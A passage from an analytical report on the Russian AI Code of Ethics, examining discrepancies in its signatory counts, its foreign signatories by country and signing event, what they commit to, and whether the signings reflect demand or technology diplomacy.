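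From June 2025 to April 2026, the total grew by almost 400. The 73 organisations account for less than a fifth of that, and the website's news list shows no other signing after June. Given what happened in 2024, much of the rest most plausibly came from members of the three associations, but the Alliance does not appear to have confirmed this.

### Who is on the Russian list

The general list of November 2023 had 247 entries, including companies, about 30 universities and 17 government bodies. The government bodies included the industrial safety regulator Rostekhnadzor, the federal transport regulator and two ministries from Karelia. Penza's digital ministry was listed twice.

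By November 2024 the AI Alliance's list had 325 entries, a net increase of 78. The Alliance now listed ministries and regulators separately, so more than 78 organisations had been added. About 50 of the entries were universities or parts of them. Companies made up roughly two-thirds of the list and ranged from small software firms to the pipeline operator Transneft and Goznak, which prints Russia's banknotes. The list also included many state institutions, among them hospitals, the Russian State Library and a geophysical observatory.

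The AI Alliance's October 2025 list has 453 signatories. Most of the 128 additions are small technology companies, and few are well known. The additions also include three universities, a robotics consortium and an association for the development of AI and robotics. The last two may be among the three associations from the September event.

Each legal entity counts as one signatory, whatever its size. Gazprom, Gazprom Neft, Gazprombank and Gazpromtrans therefore count as four, while RUSSOFT counts as one, and its members are not listed under it.

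Rosatom's Technical Academy appears twice in the list, as do companies called Soyer and Computer Vision Systems. Each company name could belong to two different firms, especially one as general as Computer Vision Systems, but the academy's second entry is almost certainly a duplicate. These repeats make up less than 1% of the list, so they hardly affect the comparison with the announced totals.

### Why the list is shorter than the total

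The gap between the list and the announced totals is much larger. In June 2025 the Alliance announced more than 900 signatories, and the September round should have brought the total close to 1,000. The Russian list of October 2025 has fewer than half that many.

Part of the difference is that the AI Alliance lists foreign signatories and state bodies separately. Its list of state bodies from March 2025 has 97 entries, and its foreign list from June 2025 has 84. Together with the 453 on the Russian list, the total is 634, or 49% of the 1,294 on the website the following April. The true share may be somewhat higher, because newer versions of the lists could include organisations that joined between those dates.

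Associates probably account for most of the rest. Adding the 325 entries of November 2024, the 84 foreign ones, the 97 state bodies and about 413 associates gives 919, which fits the "more than 900" of June 2025 well. Using the October 2025 list instead gives 1,047, about 250 short of the latest total. The three associations' members and later applicants could well account for the difference.

The gap is therefore not evidence that the Alliance invented signatories. But outsiders cannot check the associates, because the Alliance has not published their names or how many came from each association. Some companies may also be counted twice, once through their own application and once through an association.

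## Organisations from outside Russia

By June 2025 the Alliance's foreign list had 84 entries for 80 different organisations in 38 countries. Most are small companies, associations and universities, many of them African. Belarus has more organisations on the list than any other country. None of the organisations is a major AI developer. The Code covers AI that is used in Russia or affects people there, so, read literally, it hardly applies to many of them.

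### The foreign signings

The first foreign signatory seems to have been Sber Bank, Sberbank's subsidiary in Belarus. On the AI Alliance's general list of November 2023, it appears among organisations that joined in late 2022.

The first foreign group followed in July 2023, when 15 companies signed at the Russia–Africa forum in St Petersburg. The AI Alliance's *At the Russia-Africa forum, 15 foreign companies joined the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2023) lists their 12 home countries, which are Cyprus, Israel and ten African countries (Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia).

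Four Belarusian organisations joined that October at a forum on AI in Belarus. The AI Alliance's *At the II Forum of IT Academy “Artificial Intelligence in Belarus”* (2023) lists an informatics institute of the National Academy of Sciences, the company Belfin, Polesie State University and the IT institute of the Belarusian State University of Informatics. The foreign list names the informatics university itself rather than its institute. Six more organisations signed a year later, according to the AI Alliance's *Six Belarusian organizations joined the Code of Ethics* (2024). They were two more academy institutes (mathematics and applied physics), two universities, a state centre for identification systems and electronic business, and the company Intellectual Systems.

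| Date | Occasion | Foreign entries added |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, apparently | None reported | 1 (Sber Bank, Belarus) |
| July 2023 | Russia–Africa forum | 15 |
| October 2023 | AI forum in Belarus | 4 |
| November 2023 | AI Journey | 4, from Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Cuba |
| May 2024 | Russian Internet Forum | 1 (V-office, United Kingdom) |
| October 2024 | AI Ethics Forum | 8, including the African and Francophone Agency for AI |
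| October 2024 | AI forum in Belarus | 6 |
| By November 2024 | None reported | 3 |
| November 2024 to April 2025 | Probably AI Journey for most | 9 |
| June 2025 | Global Digital Forum | 33 |

These figures add up to 84. The three entries with no reported signing occasion are a communications ministry, the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute and Amrta, an AI company that appears to be from Myanmar. They had probably joined by September 2023, when the AI Alliance counted signatories from 17 jurisdictions. Russia, Belarus and the 12 countries from the Russia–Africa forum make 14, and the countries of these three entries would account for the other three. Including them also gives 27 foreign signatories for November 2023, the number the Alliance announced at the time.

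The Alliance was less careful with later totals. On 9 October 2024 it announced eight new foreign signatories but, in the same notice, repeated the previous year's total of 27. Two days later it gave a total of 42 from 24 countries, which matches the list it published that November, *Foreign jurisdictions* (2024).

There appears to be no public report of a foreign signing since June 2025. As of April 2026, the news list on the Code's website showed none. Some of the 73 organisations that joined in September 2025 may have been foreign, but the Alliance does not appear to have said so.

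### Who is on the foreign list

The list grew from 42 entries in November 2024 to 51 in April 2025, according to the AI Alliance's *Foreign jurisdictions* (2025). The June version (AI Alliance, 2025) has 33 more, the same as the number of organisations that the Alliance said had joined at the Global Digital Forum. But four of the new names appear twice: Nuru Trust Network, Glen Nests KE, Startup Campus and the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations. So 29 different organisations joined at the forum.

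The repeats look like an editing mistake. Kenya, Ghana and Indonesia each have two headings in the June list, and all four repeated organisations seem to come from those countries. Whoever updated the list probably added them under the existing headings and again with the other newcomers. Burundi is also miswritten as "Burgundy".

The Alliance announced "over 80" foreign signatories, but without the repeats the list has exactly 80. The true number could be slightly higher, because the Alliance named the Philippines among the 22 countries whose organisations joined in June, yet the list has no Philippine entry. The Russian version of the list is also numbered to 84 but has only 81 names. It omits a Congolese technology centre, Groupe MKZ Futuris and the Karda Organization for Human Rights and Development.

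The 80 are also not all companies, although the Alliance called them "foreign companies" in June 2025. They include nine universities or university faculties, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and the law school of the University of Lisbon. Many others are associations, including Serbia's AI association, Chile's robotics association and an association of electric vehicle drivers. Eight of the eleven Belarusian signatories are state universities, research institutes or similar bodies. Judging by their names, the companies include an events firm, an online trade show and a supplier of broadcast systems.

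Sixteen of the 38 countries are African. Among the former Soviet republics, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan have signatories, but Kazakhstan and Armenia do not. The only EU members are Cyprus and Portugal. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, have no signatories. The British signatory V-office is not a leading AI developer.

The absence of Chinese organisations is the most surprising. Sanctions and concern for their reputations would probably be enough to keep Western firms away from a Russian code. Chinese developers have less reason to avoid it, and they release some of the most widely used open models. Perhaps they see no benefit in signing or have not been asked.

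### When a "country" joins

Press reports sometimes describe these signatures as decisions by states. After the Russia–Africa forum, Margaret Kalekye wrote for Kenya's public broadcaster that Kenya was "among 12 African countries that have signed" the Code. The signatories were companies, and only ten of the 12 countries are in Africa. The rest of her article correctly refers to "foreign companies". Neznamov, the Commission's chairman, used similar shorthand in June 2025 when he spoke of the "massive accession of new countries".

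A Kenyan company can accept the Code only for itself. Its signature does not bind the Kenyan government or any other Kenyan firm, or change Kenyan law, and the government does not need to know about it.

At least one foreign government body has signed. The list includes "The Ministry of Communication and Technology", whose title doesn't name a country. It is almost certainly Syria's, because the list has a heading for Syria and no other entry fits under that heading. The ministry was on the list in November 2024, a few weeks before Bashar al-Assad's government fell, and was still there in June 2025. It is unclear whether Syria's new authorities know about the signature or intend to honour it. The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, another signatory, is also a state body. Neither signature amounts to a treaty, so Syria and Ethiopia have not themselves joined the code.

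Iran has a different connection with the Code. In February 2024 Neznamov signed a memorandum in Tehran with Behrouz Minaei, who represented Iran's headquarters for developing AI and robotics, according to the AI Alliance's *Memorandum of Cooperation with Iran on AI ethics research signed in Tehran* (2024). The Iranian account, CISTC's *Iran, Russia launch cooperation in AI ethics*, describes the contents in more detail. It says the two sides planned to exchange ideas, share experience of putting ethical principles into practice, hold short training courses and promote Islamic ethics. The Alliance's announcement leaves out the last of these.

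In the memorandum, the Commission and an Iranian state body agree to work together. Neither account describes this as accession to the Code, and Iran is not on the foreign list of June 2025.

### What a foreign signatory agrees to

Under the AI Alliance's Russian text of the Code, a foreign organisation is an AI actor only if it takes part in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia, or of one that concerns people who are in Russia. Supplying goods or services in Russia counts, so a Serbian firm selling diagnostic software to a hospital in Kazan is covered.

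Kampala International University, which joined in June 2025, is a harder case. Suppose it has no Russian operations and uses AI to sort applications from prospective students. If someone in Moscow applies, the university is an AI actor for that application only, and must follow the Code's rules on discrimination and human oversight when handling it. If all applicants live in Uganda, the university is not an AI actor under the Code.

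The joining clause also refers to AI actors, who agree by signing to follow the Code's recommendations. Read literally, it therefore commits a university with no link to Russia to nothing. The university and the Alliance are very unlikely to have intended this at the ceremony. More plausibly, the university meant to adopt the Code's principles for all its work and signed to say so publicly.

That reading helps explain the signature, but it makes some of the rules harder to understand. The Code requires AI actors to know and obey Russian law in all areas of their work and at every stage of creating and using AI, and a separate rule requires them to follow Russian law on personal data. It would be absurd to apply this to a campus in Kampala, so the duty presumably covers only activities that Russian law reaches anyway. Ugandan law governs the rest, regardless of the Code.

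Another rule recommends that AI actors help create conditions for Russian private investors to invest in AI, and support science and education by joining projects at leading Russian research centres and universities. It also recommends building a "national school" of AI development with national software libraries and tools. These recommendations are unremarkable for a Russian company but odd for a Ugandan university to sign up to, unless closer ties with Russia are part of the reason it joined.

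The AI Alliance has made the Code's English text less specific to Russia. The first translation, the *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* of October 2021, follows the Russian text in limiting the Code to questions that "the legislation of the Russian Federation" leaves open. A later version from the Alliance refers instead to "national legislation and international rules". The Alliance had this wording on the Code's website by May 2023, two months before the Russia–Africa forum. A reader in Kampala could reasonably take "national" to mean Ugandan. It is unclear which language version foreign organisations sign and which would prevail in a disagreement.

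The practical consequences are small in either case. A foreign signatory should presumably appoint an ethics officer like any other, and the Commission could propose removing it from the register. But the Commission has no obvious way to check how a university in Uganda uses AI, and there appears to be no report that it has tried. Such a university is bound by its own promise, and perhaps by the embarrassment of being caught breaking it.

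### The International Expert Council

In April 2026 all 23 members of the Commission came from Russian organisations. Foreign signatories have a separate forum, the International Expert Council on AI Ethics, which brings together signatories and outside specialists. According to the AI Alliance's website for the Code, the council's members share knowledge, discuss new problems and develop common approaches to using AI responsibly. One of the council's priorities is an international document on how different cultures interpret and apply universal ethical principles.

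Fadwa AlBawardi, chief executive of the Saudi firm FSAB Consulting, and Sergey Kladko of Neimark University in Russia head the Council. Kladko also sits on the Commission. The website gives a total of 40 members from 23 countries but names only 38 people. Both heads appear once at the top and again under their countries, so the total probably counts them twice.

Three of the 38 members are Russian, including Neznamov and a colleague from Sberbank. Of the other 35, about two dozen come from organisations on the June 2025 list. They include the heads of small firms such as Laska Technologies in Zambia and Soft Azure in Nigeria, and one person from each of the two Ugandan universities. More than two-thirds of the foreign signatories have no member. Nobody represents Belarus, which has eleven signatories, and five members are from the Philippines, which has no organisation on the list.

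As the Alliance describes it, the Council has no vote on applications, changes to the Code or the removal of signatories. A member from Lusaka can help write the document on cultural differences, but the Commission and the ethics officers make the decisions about the Code. Foreign signatories might have some influence through their officers, who should be able to vote in Commission elections. There are 80 foreign signatories and more than 450 organisations on the Russian list, so the foreign signatories would need Russian allies to elect anyone.

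### Demand or diplomacy

Neznamov said the June 2025 signing "confirms the global demand for ethical standards in AI". The Alliance had earlier called the first Belarusian signatures an important step towards a common approach to AI ethics in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It also took Belarusian interest as proof that the Code's principles are universal, but four organisations in Russia's closest ally are weak evidence for that.

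There may well be some demand for the Code outside Russia. Signing was voluntary, and a small firm or university without a legal department might reasonably prefer a ready-made code to writing its own. But an organisation that only wanted ethical principles had other choices. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a global recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, a month after the Code's first signing. The signatures do not show why organisations chose the Russian text or whether they compared it with UNESCO's.

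Another explanation is that the foreign signings are technology diplomacy, which helps Russia build contacts and sell its technology abroad. There appears to be no independent study of the Code from this angle. Papyshev and Yarime called the Code a "regulatory gift", but they were writing about domestic policy. The evidence for this explanation is therefore limited to how the signings took place and what the organisers said about them.

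When the founders signed the Code in 2021, the presidential official Tatyana Matveeva said that joining would help Russian developers enter international markets, according to HSE University. In June 2025 the AI Alliance said that foreign accession "strengthens the position of Russia and its partners in the global technology market". Shortly before the signing, the Global Digital Forum promoted the Code as a "global focal point", and its website carried the headline "Africa Ready to Learn from Russia".

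On the day the 15 companies joined the Code at the Russia–Africa forum, Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin welcomed them and also offered South Africa a memorandum on developing AI. He said in TASS's *Sber ready to work with South Africa in developing AI technologies* (2023) that South Africa could become a centre of competence for the whole continent and that Sber would be "delighted to help".

The Russian state has since backed a separate international body, the AI Alliance Network. TASS reported that its founders signed their agreement at AI Journey in Putin's presence, and that the aims mentioned there included common principles of AI regulation and ethics. Neznamov is its secretary general. By late 2025 it had 28 member organisations from 21 countries, according to Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* (2025). Joining the network does not mean signing the Code,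 but the same people run both, and both give Russia regular contact with AI organisations abroad.

Diplomacy and trade explain the pattern of foreign signings better than demand does. Most organisations joined in groups at events in Russia or Belarus, and some already had Russian connections, such as the Ghana-Russia Center and the Moroccan committee for the World Youth Festival, which Russia organises. If demand were the main cause, more organisations would probably have applied on their own between forums, which they could do by email.

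The diplomatic results, though, are modest. A government hoping to export its approach to AI would want foreign regulators and large developers to sign, and the Code has attracted hardly any. The two explanations are compatible, since a firm in Lusaka can care about AI ethics and also want a Russian customer. Evidence that foreign signatories had used the Code in their own work, for example in a published AI policy or a changed product, would be a better sign of demand than another signing ceremony, but the Alliance does not appear to have published any.
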